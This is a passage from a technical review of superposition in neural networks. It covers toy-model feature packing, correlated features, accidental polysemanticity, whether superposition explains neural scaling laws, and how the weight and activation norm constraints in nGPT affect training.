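If K is above 3, this gain shrinks as Cᵢ grows, so the best allocation spreads capacity over several features until each would benefit equally from more. The gain grows with Cᵢ if K is below 3, so any feature that gets capacity should get a whole dimension.

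Only features of intermediate importance share dimensions. Features above some importance λ each get a full dimension, and the model drops those below 2λ/(K − 1). The upper threshold is (K − 1)/2 times the lower one, a ratio of 8.5 for p = 0.1 but only 1.3 for p = 0.5.

The condition K > 3 is specific to this loss and need not hold for others. But Scherlis and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they replaced squaring with ReLU, or its smooth relative GELU, in both the task and the model. Fairly dense features went abruptly from being dropped to having a dedicated dimension, while sparse features made the transition more gradually, sharing dimensions in between. The network of Elhage and colleagues differs in that capacities stay near 1/2 over a large range of importance and sparsity. With six features in three dimensions, even a feature orders of magnitude more important than the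 rest shared a dimension.

### Blocks and eigenvalues

The capacities of all features add up to at most m. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total reaches m only if the directions fall into mutually perpendicular blocks and each block is a tight frame, meaning its directions cover its dimensions evenly. Antipodal pairs, triangles and pentagons are small blocks of this kind.

The sum-of-squares model instead puts all the features that share dimensions into one large block. Within a block, a feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its direction. The best solution to the sum-of-squares task already has this property, but for the ReLU network it might be an unwanted constraint. Small blocks loosen that constraint because each can have its own scale. Block size also matters for interpretability, because small blocks let us choose coordinates that each mix only a few features,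 while every coordinate in a large block mixes many.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) shows how to find the blocks from the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ. Suppose three unit vectors form a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair of unit vectors lies along a third axis. F then stretches every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector along the axis by 2. These factors are F's eigenvalues, and the corresponding eigenspaces, the plane and the axis, identify the two groups. Dividing the squared length of a feature's vector by its eigenvalue gives the feature's capacity, which is 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair. Reordering the features leaves F unchanged but scrambles the table of their overlaps.

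Ivanov and colleagues prove that this works whenever the capacities add up to exactly m. Every feature then lies within a single eigenspace, and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame. But the eigenvalues alone don't always identify the shape. A regular pentagon has an eigenvalue of 5/2, and so does a triangle combined with two perpendicular unit vectors in the same plane. Telling them apart requires checking the overlaps within the group.

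The theory assumes that training uses up all the available capacity. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in 3,200 training runs of the toy model, with 1,024 features and widths m from 16 to 512. The total capacity used was close to m throughout. It fell slightly further below m when features were very sparse, and a few of these features were spread over several eigenspaces. They have verified the assumption only in toy models.

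Even if a large network came close to the limit, we could infer little about the shapes its features form. In the earlier example of 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, random directions of equal length have a total capacity of about 990, which is within 1% of the limit, yet they form no pairs, triangles or pentagons.

### Features that occur together

All the features so far were independent, but real features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues gave the toy model groups of features that were always active at the same time, though with unrelated values. The networks tended to put the features of a group at right angles to each other. When there was no room for this, the networks placed the features side by side, and when space was tighter still, merged them into one direction representing their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

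Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia networks, in which "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas", are of the same kind. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Words in such passages are correlated so that a few dimensions capture much of the variation, which makes overlap useful.

The simplest example is two features that always have the same value, stored in one dimension with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. When both have the value 1, each reconstruction gets 1/2 from its own feature and 1/2 from interference by the other, so the network rebuilds both perfectly. This also allows smaller weights, because the squared lengths of the directions add up to 1 instead of 2. In general, a network that keeps d features apart and filters out the interference needs a total squared length of about d, while one that uses correlations to store them in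 m dimensions can need only m. Correlated features are therefore more likely to overlap in this way when the layer is narrow or when training penalises large weights (weight decay).

Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, each correlated most strongly with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle that followed the cycle. With six to ten dimensions they formed antipodal pairs, and with 12 they were all at right angles to one another.

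In the Wikipedia networks, the directions for the months also formed a circle, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though their directions overlapped. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a network of width 200. The clusters weakened at width 800 but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. So correlations could explain the similar circles and clusters in language models, which are also usually trained with weight decay.

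Useful and harmful overlap can coexist in one network. Prieto and colleagues found that, at width 800 and with an accuracy threshold of 0.5, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The word "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an R² above 0.5 on real passages but close to zero when each was the only word in the input. In 81% of the passages with "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. Such a network seems to reconstruct the word partly from its context, which is efficient but would fail in an unusual context.

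Circles can also form for reasons unrelated to superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there were no correlations to exploit, but the network's representations of the cities still formed a map. The network had stored two numbers per city, equivalent to its coordinates, because the task required them. When the researchers kept only the directions that encoded these two numbers, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions instead, it fell to 22%. It therefore helps to check whether features tend to occur together when interpreting a circle or map they form in a trained network.

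### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Training can also put several features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Victor Lecomte, Kushal Thaman and colleagues showed this in *Incidental polysemanticity*, using a variant of the toy model with at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ d), no bias, and exactly one active feature per input. Training also penalises the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

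This penalty causes a winner-takes-all process. Reconstruction pushes each of a feature's weights up in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty pushes them all down by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight for it.

With d features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same leading neuron. There are about d²/2 pairs of features, so we should expect about d²/(2m) such collisions. In half of them, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one loses the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The output ReLU separates them, and both features keep the neuron. This leaves about d²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

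Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this formula fairly well. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and four at the largest. Reducing the number to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 for every feature, so adding neurons is an inefficient way to avoid accidental polysemanticity.

These paired features meet both conditions in the definition of superposition, since their directions overlap and the readout recovers both. But the network didn't need the overlap to save space.

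The result may depend heavily on the data. In this data, two features are never active together, so a collision with opposite signs does no harm. One reader commented that polysemanticity would probably drop a lot, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely do, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in practice, although the later paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

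Starting values matter in other toy models as well. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that networks with negative initial biases ended up with more neurons that respond to a single feature, because training settled on a different solution. Training therefore does not always find the arrangement with the lowest loss.

### From toy models to large networks

Toy models show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not how common it is in large networks, which differ from toy models in ways that might matter a lot. The model of Elhage and colleagues is trained to reproduce every feature, each with a fixed importance. A language model is trained only to predict text, so its training doesn't reward keeping features that don't help with that.

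The toy model's readout also applies a separate ReLU to every feature, which makes interference unusually easy to remove. An MLP block has far too few neurons to do this for each feature, so the arrangements that work best in a real transformer may be different.

We also can't simply measure the capacities in a language model and compare them with the fractions above, because the formula needs the directions of all the features. Leaving some out makes the rest look better separated than they are. For example, someone who had found only one feature of an antipodal pair would calculate its capacity as 1 instead of 1/2.

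Elhage and colleagues were much more confident that superposition carries over to real networks than that the geometry does. They thought there was a good chance that the shapes were at least partly an artifact of their toy model.

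## Does superposition make models more efficient?

In toy models, superposition lets a narrow layer reconstruct its features with less error than if it kept a few features and dropped the rest. If language models benefit in the same way, this could help explain why they improve so predictably as they get bigger. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that interference between features is an important reason why a model's loss, its average prediction error, falls as its width grows.

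Loss tends to follow power laws. If it is proportional to 1/mᵃ, where m is the model's width, it falls by the same percentage each time the width doubles, and that percentage is larger when a is larger.

### Common and rare features

Liu and colleagues used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues but made some features more common than others. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, which falls as i increases, and when active it takes a random value between 0 and 2. On average, one feature is active per input. The largest experiments had 10,240 features and model widths from 8 to 1,024.

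They also wanted to control how many features the network represents without changing the data. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights, tends to eliminate the directions of rare features. Liu and colleagues added a reversed version, which they call weight growth. With learning rate η and strength γ, the extra change to a feature direction w at each step is

−ηγw, if γ is positive (weight decay)

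+η|γ|w(1/|w| − 1), if γ is negative (weight growth).

The second rule lengthens directions shorter than 1 and shortens longer ones. By varying γ, the researchers could move the network smoothly from what they call weak superposition, where it represents about m features, to strong superposition, where it represents every feature.

In the weak regime, nearly all the loss comes from dropped features. The average squared value of an active feature is 4/3, so a network that represents the m most common features perfectly has a loss of

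(4/3) Σ pᵢ, summed over i > m.

If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1 and many more features than dimensions, this sum is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. If the frequencies fall exponentially or linearly instead, the loss doesn't follow a power law.

In the strong regime, the loss comes from overlaps between feature directions. If only feature j is active, with value 1, its projection onto another feature's direction is typically about 1/√m in size, where m is the model's width, as the Welch bound suggests for evenly spread directions. A negative bias of similar size removes much of this interference but also lowers the reading of feature j by about 1/√m. The loss squares both errors, so each contributes an amount proportional to 1/m. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss, whatever the exact feature frequencies.

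This argument is rough, since Liu and colleagues did not solve the model mathematically, but their experimental results are consistent with it. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 when frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly.

In the strong regime, how fast the loss falls depends on the data when feature frequencies are very unequal. Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps near 1/√m in the way the argument requires, and the network packs the remaining, rarer features closer together. If those features dominate the loss, it should fall as 1/m^(2(α−1)). The measured exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the data start to matter when α exceeds 1.5. Liu and colleagues found this rule by observation and cannot fully explain it. Adding the two contributions would eventually give the smaller exponent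 instead, because the contribution that falls more slowly would dominate.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that increasing the width alone can take the toy model from representing some features to representing all of them. Above a critical width, the loss again falls as 1/m and grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. Liu and colleagues had instead found the loss roughly proportional to that number when they varied its average from 1 to about 7.5.

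### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature. A model's final matrix, the language-model head, has one direction per token. The model scores each possible next token by projecting its last activation vector onto that token's direction.

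The heads resembled the toy model's strong regime. Every token's vector had nonzero length, and the average squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as 1/m, though the measurements were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, which is in the range where the toy model's loss falls as 1/m.

To test the loss itself, they evaluated the models on four collections of text and fitted

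L = C/mᵃ + L₀.

The fit used the same C and a for all models but a separate L₀ for each combination of model family and text collection, giving 18 fitted numbers. L₀ accounts for the uncertainty about the next token that remains however wide the model is. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

They also inferred an exponent for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Chinchilla's loss falls as the number of parameters N grows, with an exponent of 0.35. N grows with width m as m^2.52, so the exponent for width is 0.35 × 2.52, or 0.88 ± 0.06.

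With these exponents, doubling the width removes 47% or 46% of the width-dependent part of the loss, compared with 50% for an exact 1/m law. The total loss can fall by much less. For example, if the width-dependent part were 0.2 out of a total loss of 2.2, doubling the width would reduce the total by about 4%. Doubling the width of a Chinchilla model also requires about 5.7 times as many parameters.

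### Is superposition the cause?

The fits are decent evidence that part of the loss falls roughly as 1/m. They are much weaker evidence that superposition is the reason.

The measurements of the head would be similar if its directions were random. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and these models have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions must overlap if every token has one. The average squared overlap of random directions in m dimensions is exactly 1/m. The measured overlaps therefore suggest that token directions are fairly spread out, but not that training has packed them especially well.

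Tokens are also a questionable stand-in for features, because the features that interpretability researchers look for are mostly in the middle of the network, which this analysis did not measure. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the fit as support for an interpretation of the head, not as an explanation of how loss scales throughout the network.

The head's task also differs from the toy model's, because the head predicts one token instead of reconstructing a list of features. Liu and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the exponent. If the last activation vector points exactly along the correct token's direction and all overlaps are small, the width-dependent part of the prediction loss is proportional to the squared overlaps. But a real model often has to spread its probability over several plausible tokens, so its activation vector can't point exactly along each of their directions.

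Other mechanisms can produce the same exponent. If many units estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the squared error of their average is inversely proportional to the number of units. Liu and colleagues discuss theories of this kind, but think such theories apply mainly to models with more capacity than they need.

The results are evidence against the simplest alternative, in which models drop rare tokens. With 50,000 tokens and α = 1, increasing the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the loss from dropped tokens by only about 18%. Shi and colleagues suggest testing superposition more directly by checking whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature frequencies change.

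### Width and depth

Wider models also tend to be deeper, which makes the effect of width hard to isolate. A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to m² times its number of layers, so Chinchilla's m^2.52 scaling implies that depth grew about as fast as the square root of width.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, refitted about 200 Chinchilla results with separate terms for width, depth and training data. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08, which strengthens the case for a 1/m law. The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, also consistent with 1, but they attribute this to averaging across middle layers, most of which make similar small updates whose errors partly cancel. An exponent near 1 is therefore compatible with quite different mechanisms.

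In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) combine these results into a broader hypothesis that general mechanisms fix the exponents for training time, width and depth, while the data and architecture change only the coefficients. They consider the evidence from the Pythia models less conclusive for width and depth than for training time, because the models cover a limited range of sizes.

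The formula puts the losses from limited training, width and depth in the ratio 3:2:1 when a developer divides computing power optimally. Width then accounts for a third of the reducible loss, so doubling the width alone would remove a sixth of that loss. Halving all of the reducible loss would take 64 times as much computing power.

With a fixed number of parameters, a wider model has to be shallower. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, studied this trade-off in language models of 152 shapes, with 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. They estimate that a model with ten times as many parameters should be 2.9 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide. Liu and Gore's formula gives a factor of about 2.2 for both depth and width, though it is meant for larger models.

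Sun and colleagues also measured what they call gradient superposition. For each input, they considered the matrix J of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its inputs. They averaged JᵀJ over inputs and defined F as the square root of the sum of the averaged matrix's squared entries. F is large when the outputs respond strongly to small input changes or when the responses to different changes overlap.

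F combines the strength of responses with their overlap. Among models with the same number of parameters, those with a lower F tended to have a lower loss at each size from 10 million parameters up, with correlations of at least 0.95. The correlation was −0.19 at 1 million parameters and −0.06 at 1.6 million. Because F doesn't count features, we can't tell from these correlations whether storing more features in a layer helps or hurts.

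### Training speed

Superposition might also affect how quickly a model learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" that multiplies each of 1,024 features by a fixed number. Feature i is active with probability proportional to 1/i^α, and the teacher multiplies it by 1/i^β.

A student without superposition has one dimension per feature. It learns each feature separately, at a speed proportional to the feature's frequency, so rare features have to wait. In the middle of training, its loss falls with time t as

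1/t^((α + 2β − 1)/α).

For α = 1.1 and β = 0, the exponent is 0.09, so training ten times as long reduces the loss by only 19%.

The other students compress the features into fewer dimensions, using fixed random directions. This mixes the training signals from common and rare features, so they learn all the features at a similar rate. The exponent was about 1 regardless of α and β, which means training ten times as long reduces the loss by about 90%. It stayed about 1 when Chen and colleagues let the students learn the directions.

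Chen and colleagues describe this as an acceleration of up to tenfold, but the ten is a ratio of exponents, so it doesn't mean that training takes a tenth of the time. The tenfold figure also comes from a setting where the student without superposition is especially slow. At the other end of the tested range, with α = 2 and β = 0.5, the formula gives an exponent of 1 even without superposition.

The advantage is also temporary, because a compressed student's loss eventually levels off above zero, while the uncompressed student can keep improving. The students differ in more than their number of dimensions, since only the compressed ones have a bias and a ReLU. The exponent of 1 appears only with these additions, and Chen and colleagues cannot yet explain why it is 1.

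It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Chen and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam. These adjust the step size for each weight, which might already help with rare features. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has established a comparable acceleration in trained language models.

### Which resource does superposition save?

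Superposition saves width, but its effect on other resources depends on what it is compared with. The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 features, ten of them active, and adds an MLP block with 4,000 neurons that receives them from the layer. It compares storing the features in 1,000 shared dimensions with giving each its own dimension.

| Arrangement | Values stored per token | Weights into the block | Multiplications per token |
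|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shared dimensions | 1,000 | 4 million | 4 million |
| 100,000 separate dimensions, all processed | 100,000 | 400 million | 400 million |
| 100,000 separate dimensions, only active ones processed | 10, plus 10 index numbers | 400 million | 40,000 |

Sharing reduces all three columns by a factor of 100 compared with an ordinary layer that processes every dimension. Compared with a system that skips inactive features, it still uses fewer weights but needs 100 times as many multiplications. Skipping individual features is awkward on current chips, which are built to multiply large blocks of numbers, so the first comparison is usually more realistic.

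Using fewer weights gives training less freedom to set connections. If each feature has its own dimension, training can set each of the 400 million connections between features and neurons independently. When features share dimensions, the strength of a connection is the overlap between the feature's direction and the neuron's weights, so 4 million weights determine all 400 million connections. This constraint matters when the model computes new features, which can require more width than storing them.

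Superposition doesn't increase the number of bits a layer can hold, which depends only on the layer's width and the range and precision of its coordinates. The features need few bits because they are sparse, and the list in the table's last row uses that sparsity without overlapping the features.

A narrow layer can also need a very large readout. A separate linear readout for every feature has m × d weights, which is 100 million here. A transformer layer of width 1,000 has about 12 million weights, so the readout would be as large as about eight layers. The language-model head is a readout of this kind. In the smallest GPT-2 model, it maps 768 dimensions to about 50,000 tokens and has 39 million weights, nearly a third of the model's parameters. A network can avoid needing this many weights for its internal features only if it never has to read them all out separately.

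Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might be less useful if only active neurons used compute, because neurons dedicated to single features could then use as little compute as shared ones. They predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

Developers can also add width without adding much computation. In *Virtual Width Networks* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team made a language model's representation eight times as wide while keeping the computation in its main layers nearly constant. Training for next-token prediction became more than twice as fast. This suggests width was limiting the model, though it doesn't show that interference was the reason. Each doubling of the virtual width brought roughly the same gain. Under a 1/m law, each doubling would bring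 half the gain of the one before, but that law may not apply to this kind of width because the main layers stay narrow.

### Would more superposition help?

Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that encouraging superposition could allow smaller models to match larger ones. At the same width, their toy models had a lower loss with strong superposition than with weak superposition. But they compared weight growth with weight decay, and they describe no setting without either. The comparison is therefore better evidence that suppressing features hurts a model than that promoting them improves on ordinary training.

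The language-model head may also have little left to gain, as the models Shi and colleagues examined already represent every token there without weight growth. They found no general result showing that superposition improves generalisation, uses training data or parameters more efficiently, or reduces the arithmetic needed to run a model.

Liu and colleagues cite nGPT as a promising example. This transformer fixes the lengths of its activation vectors and of the rows of its weight matrices. They regard these constraints as similar to weight growth and suggest that both promote superposition, which might explain why nGPT trains faster. Their paper does not test that explanation.

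## What do norm constraints do to the packing?

A norm constraint fixes the length, or norm, of a vector. A constraint on weights can force features to overlap, because if every feature direction must have length 1, a network with more features than dimensions can't drop the extra features by shrinking their directions. A constraint on activations makes active features share a fixed length, so a stronger feature leaves less for the others, even when their directions are at right angles. nGPT, the transformer that Liu and colleagues cite as possibly benefiting from superposition, constrains both weights and activations.

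### Fixing the length of weight vectors

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues drops a feature by giving it a direction of length zero. If all d feature directions in an m-dimensional space must have length 1, their total squared overlap, summed over ordered pairs, is at least d(d − m)/m, regardless of training. For four features in two dimensions the minimum is 4, which two antipodal pairs achieve.

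Superposition requires features to be recoverable as well as overlapping. Suppose only the first of the four features matters. The network can give it one dimension and point the other three along the second dimension. The total squared overlap is now 6, and no readout can tell the three features apart. Large negative biases can then suppress their outputs. The network has in effect dropped three features while keeping every direction at length 1. Similarly, a wider network could give m − 1 features a dimension each and put all the others in the last one, so the constraint need not use up more than one dimension.

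Training may still spread the directions out, as it did in Liu and colleagues' weight-growth experiments. The constraint rules out one way of dropping features, but whether the network then stores more of them depends on what lowers the loss.

In a transformer, developers can fix the length of a row or column of a weight matrix, such as the weights of one neuron, but many features of the residual stream have no row or column of their own. If several neurons write a feature together, its strength depends on their activations, so it can be weak even though each neuron's output vector has length 1. Tokens are the main exception, since each has its own vector in the embedding matrices.

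### Fixing the length of the activation vector

Suppose k features are active, each with value 1, and their directions are at right angles. The activation vector has length √k. If the network divides the vector by its length, each feature reads 1/√k:

| Active features (k) | Length before | Reading of each feature | Sum of squared readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
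| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A feature's reading can therefore halve even though its value hasn't changed and no other feature overlaps with it. All readings shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. Features with values 3 and 1 give readings of 0.95 and 0.32, which is still three to one. But the overall scale is lost, so two features with value 1 give the same readings as two features with value 2.

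A network can preserve the scale by keeping one component always active. If a constant feature has the value 4, another feature with value 1 reads 0.243 when it is the only other active feature and 0.224 when it is one of four. The readings are almost independent of k, but the constant takes up most of the length.

When directions overlap, dividing by the length shrinks the interference as much as the signal, but it can still make a simple threshold work better. In the earlier example of 100,000 features with random directions in m = 1,000 dimensions, the typical interference with k active features was √(k/m), which grows with k. After normalisation it is 1/√m, or 0.032, for any k. With a threshold of five times this level, 0.158, the readout wrongly marks an average of only about 0.03 inactive features as active, whether ten or twenty features are active. This is equivalent to using a threshold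 on the original projections that rises with √k, from 0.5 for ten active features to 0.71 for twenty. However, the readout also misses some active features, about 0.3 on average when twenty are active and half of them when forty are.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Most transformers already normalise activations. Before a block reads the residual stream, a normalisation layer rescales a copy of it. The simpler kind, RMSNorm, divides a vector x by the root mean square of its coordinates:

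RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((x₁² + … + x_m²)/m),

where γ is a list of learned gains and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Before the gains, the result always has length √m, so it lies on a sphere.

LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). The result lies in a flat space with m − 1 dimensions. Dividing by the standard deviation then puts it on a sphere within that space. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 2) into (1.39, 0.46, 0.93), while LayerNorm turns it into (1.22, −1.22, 0). Both results have length √3, but LayerNorm's coordinates sum to zero. LayerNorm then applies gains, as RMSNorm does, and adds a learned bias. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid in both methods.

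LayerNorm's missing dimension makes some of the next layer's weights redundant. If the inputs always sum to zero, adding the same number to all of a neuron's weights doesn't change its output. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) proved that this reduces a measure of the next matrix's effective number of parameters by one half per output, while RMSNorm causes no reduction. The proof covers single linear layers with squared loss. The effect on packing is tiny, since going from 1,000 dimensions to 999 raises the minimum total squared overlap of 100,000 features by about 0.1%.

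Because these layers rescale only a copy, the residual stream itself can keep growing. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) explain this growth in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*. If L blocks each add an independent vector of length 1, the stream is about √L long. The next block must then write a vector of about that length to have a comparable influence. In their standard 0.5-billion-parameter model, the stream did get longer with depth.

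### How nGPT works

Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, normalise the stream itself and the weights as well. The name stands for "normalized Transformer", and the design works as follows:

1. **Weights.** After each training step, the training code rescales every token embedding to length 1. It does the same to the vectors in the attention and MLP matrices that read from the stream or write to it. When a neuron multiplies its input weights with the stream, the result is the cosine of the angle between them.
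2. **Reading.** Each attention or MLP block reads the stream h directly, without LayerNorm or RMSNorm. The model rescales the block's output to length 1, which gives a vector h′.
3. **Updating.** The stream moves part of the way towards h′ and returns to the sphere: h ← Norm(h + α(h′ − h)). Norm divides a vector by its length, and α is a list of learned step sizes, one per coordinate.
4. **Scaling.** Learned factors enlarge the cosines where the model needs larger numbers.
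5. **Training.** The recipe drops weight decay and the usual warm-up period with a low learning rate.

Suppose the stream h is (1, 0), a block outputs (0, 1), and α is 0.25 for both coordinates. The update gives (0.75, 0.25), which has length 0.79, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.95, 0.32). Adding the block's output has therefore reduced the existing first coordinate from 1 to 0.95. In the trained model with 0.5 billion parameters, α averaged 0.25 for attention blocks and 0.37 for MLP blocks.

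The scaling factors are necessary because cosines lie between −1 and 1. A language model turns token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and scores between −1 and 1, no token's probability could exceed about 0.02%. nGPT therefore multiplies each token's score by a learned scale, which averaged about 60 in one trained model. It applies similar factors to the MLP neurons and to the vectors that attention compares.

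### How much faster does it train?

Loshchilov and colleagues trained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and tuned the learning rate for both nGPT and a standard transformer. nGPT reached the same loss in about 4 times fewer steps with contexts of 1,000 tokens, 10 times fewer with 4,000, and 20 times fewer with 8,000. Each step took 80% longer at 4,000 tokens and 60% longer at 8,000, so training was about 5.6 and 12.5 times faster at those lengths. The team expected better-optimised code to reduce the extra time per step.

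Franke and colleagues found a much smaller advantage. They trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on 5 to 70 billion tokens, and nGPT learned 1.8 times as fast as a standard transformer. nGPT includes QK normalisation, which rescales the queries and keys that attention compares. When the standard model had it too, nGPT learned only 1.29 times as fast. nGPT's training steps also took nearly 10% longer, so it saved only a modest amount of time over the better baseline.

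The baseline is probably only part of the explanation, since even 1.8 is far below 4. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so the original runs went through it up to 50 times, while Franke and colleagues used each text at most once. They also trained for less time and with contexts of 2,000 tokens. A mistake in their version of nGPT seems unlikely, because it matched the losses of the official public code in a short test. However, that code differs from what Loshchilov and colleagues used for their paper.

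In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) tested a newer version at a larger scale, training mixture-of-experts models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. These models combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, which carry a running summary of the text. The largest nGPT model needed about half as many tokens as its standard counterpart to reach the same validation loss, with an overhead of about 6%. After a trillion tokens, its validation loss was 3% lower.

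This comparison changes the architecture, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule together, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg lacked the compute to test every change separately. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, one change to the optimiser reduced the number of tokens needed by 15–20%. Loshchilov and Ginsburg think most of the gain comes from the normalised architecture and the full recipe, not from that change alone.

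*Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) gives some evidence that the recipe matters. It also compares nGPT with a standard 30-billion-parameter hybrid model, using the ordinary AdamW optimiser and about 500 billion tokens. The two reached similar training losses in 16-bit arithmetic.

Arithmetic in 4 bits is faster, but it rounds numbers so coarsely that standard transformers usually need extra corrective steps to train well. The paper's main finding is that nGPT trained stably in 4 bits without two of the usual steps. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, going from 16 to 4 bits raised the loss from 1.46 to 1.50 for nGPT and from 1.47 to 1.52 for the standard transformer, which still used those steps. The large hybrid nGPT got almost no worse, although both hybrids kept the last 15% of their layers at higher precision.

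The explanation is that the products in a weighted sum were slightly more correlated in nGPT than in a standard transformer, with an average correlation of 0.0013 compared with 0.0001. Rounding errors in the individual products were about equally large in both architectures, but over 4,096 coordinates the higher correlation made the ratio of signal to rounding noise in the sum about five times as high in nGPT. nGPT has to spread its signal over many coordinates, whereas the signal in a standard transformer can be concentrated in a few very large ones.

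The 4-bit results are not evidence that nGPT has more superposition, because a signal can be spread over many coordinates without many features sharing the same dimensions. For example, a layer with only one feature would spread that feature over all its coordinates if the feature's direction were diagonal.

### Is superposition the reason?

The case for superposition rests on Liu and colleagues' analogy between nGPT's constraints and weight growth. The analogy is weakest for the output matrix, where ordinary language models already represent every token without weight growth. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training loss may encourage this, because a token vector that points away from the current context lowers an unlikely token's score more than a zero vector would. nGPT's output matrix is also less constrained than it looks, because nGPT can in effect shrink a token's output vector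 by giving the token a small learned scale. Loshchilov and Ginsburg point out that this scale plays the same role as the length of the token's output vector in a standard transformer.

Easier optimisation is the main rival explanation. Franke and colleagues illustrate it with a loss of ½(λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂²), which is steeper in one direction than in the other. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x₁ by 1 − ηλ₁ and x₂ by 1 − ηλ₂ at each step. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 100, the best learning rate shrinks both errors by about 2% per step, because a higher rate would make x₂ overshoot further. Reducing the errors a hundredfold then takes about 230 steps. If rescaling made the two λs equal, one step would be enough. Real losses are more complicated, but normalisation could help in the same way by allowing one learning rate to suit more of the weights.

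Fixing the length of weight vectors also makes it more predictable how far each training step rotates them. A change of 0.01 at right angles to a weight vector turns it by about 0.6° if its length is 1 but only 0.06° if its length is 10. In a standard transformer, weight lengths drift during training, so the same learning rate can produce different rotations at different times.

Several results fit this explanation better than the one based on superposition:

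- *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* reports that nGPT's loss hardly changed over a hundredfold range of learning rates, while the standard transformer's quickly got worse at high rates. It also cites *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) as evidence that such constraints make training stable and let developers reuse settings across model sizes.
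- The speedup that Loshchilov and colleagues reported grew with context length. Superposition within each token's vector gives no obvious reason for this. Attention might, since they found that many attention matrices in the standard models had nearly collapsed to fewer dimensions, and those in nGPT had not.
- Franke and colleagues improved nGPT slightly by letting weight vectors be shorter than 1. The reduction in loss over a standard baseline rose from 3.0% to 3.4%. If nGPT gained mainly by preventing vectors from shrinking, this change should have hurt.

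The last result is suggestive at best. It comes from single training runs, and the weights in Franke and colleagues' variant of nGPT stayed close to length 1 even though they could shrink. The bound may have had much the same effect as a fixed length.

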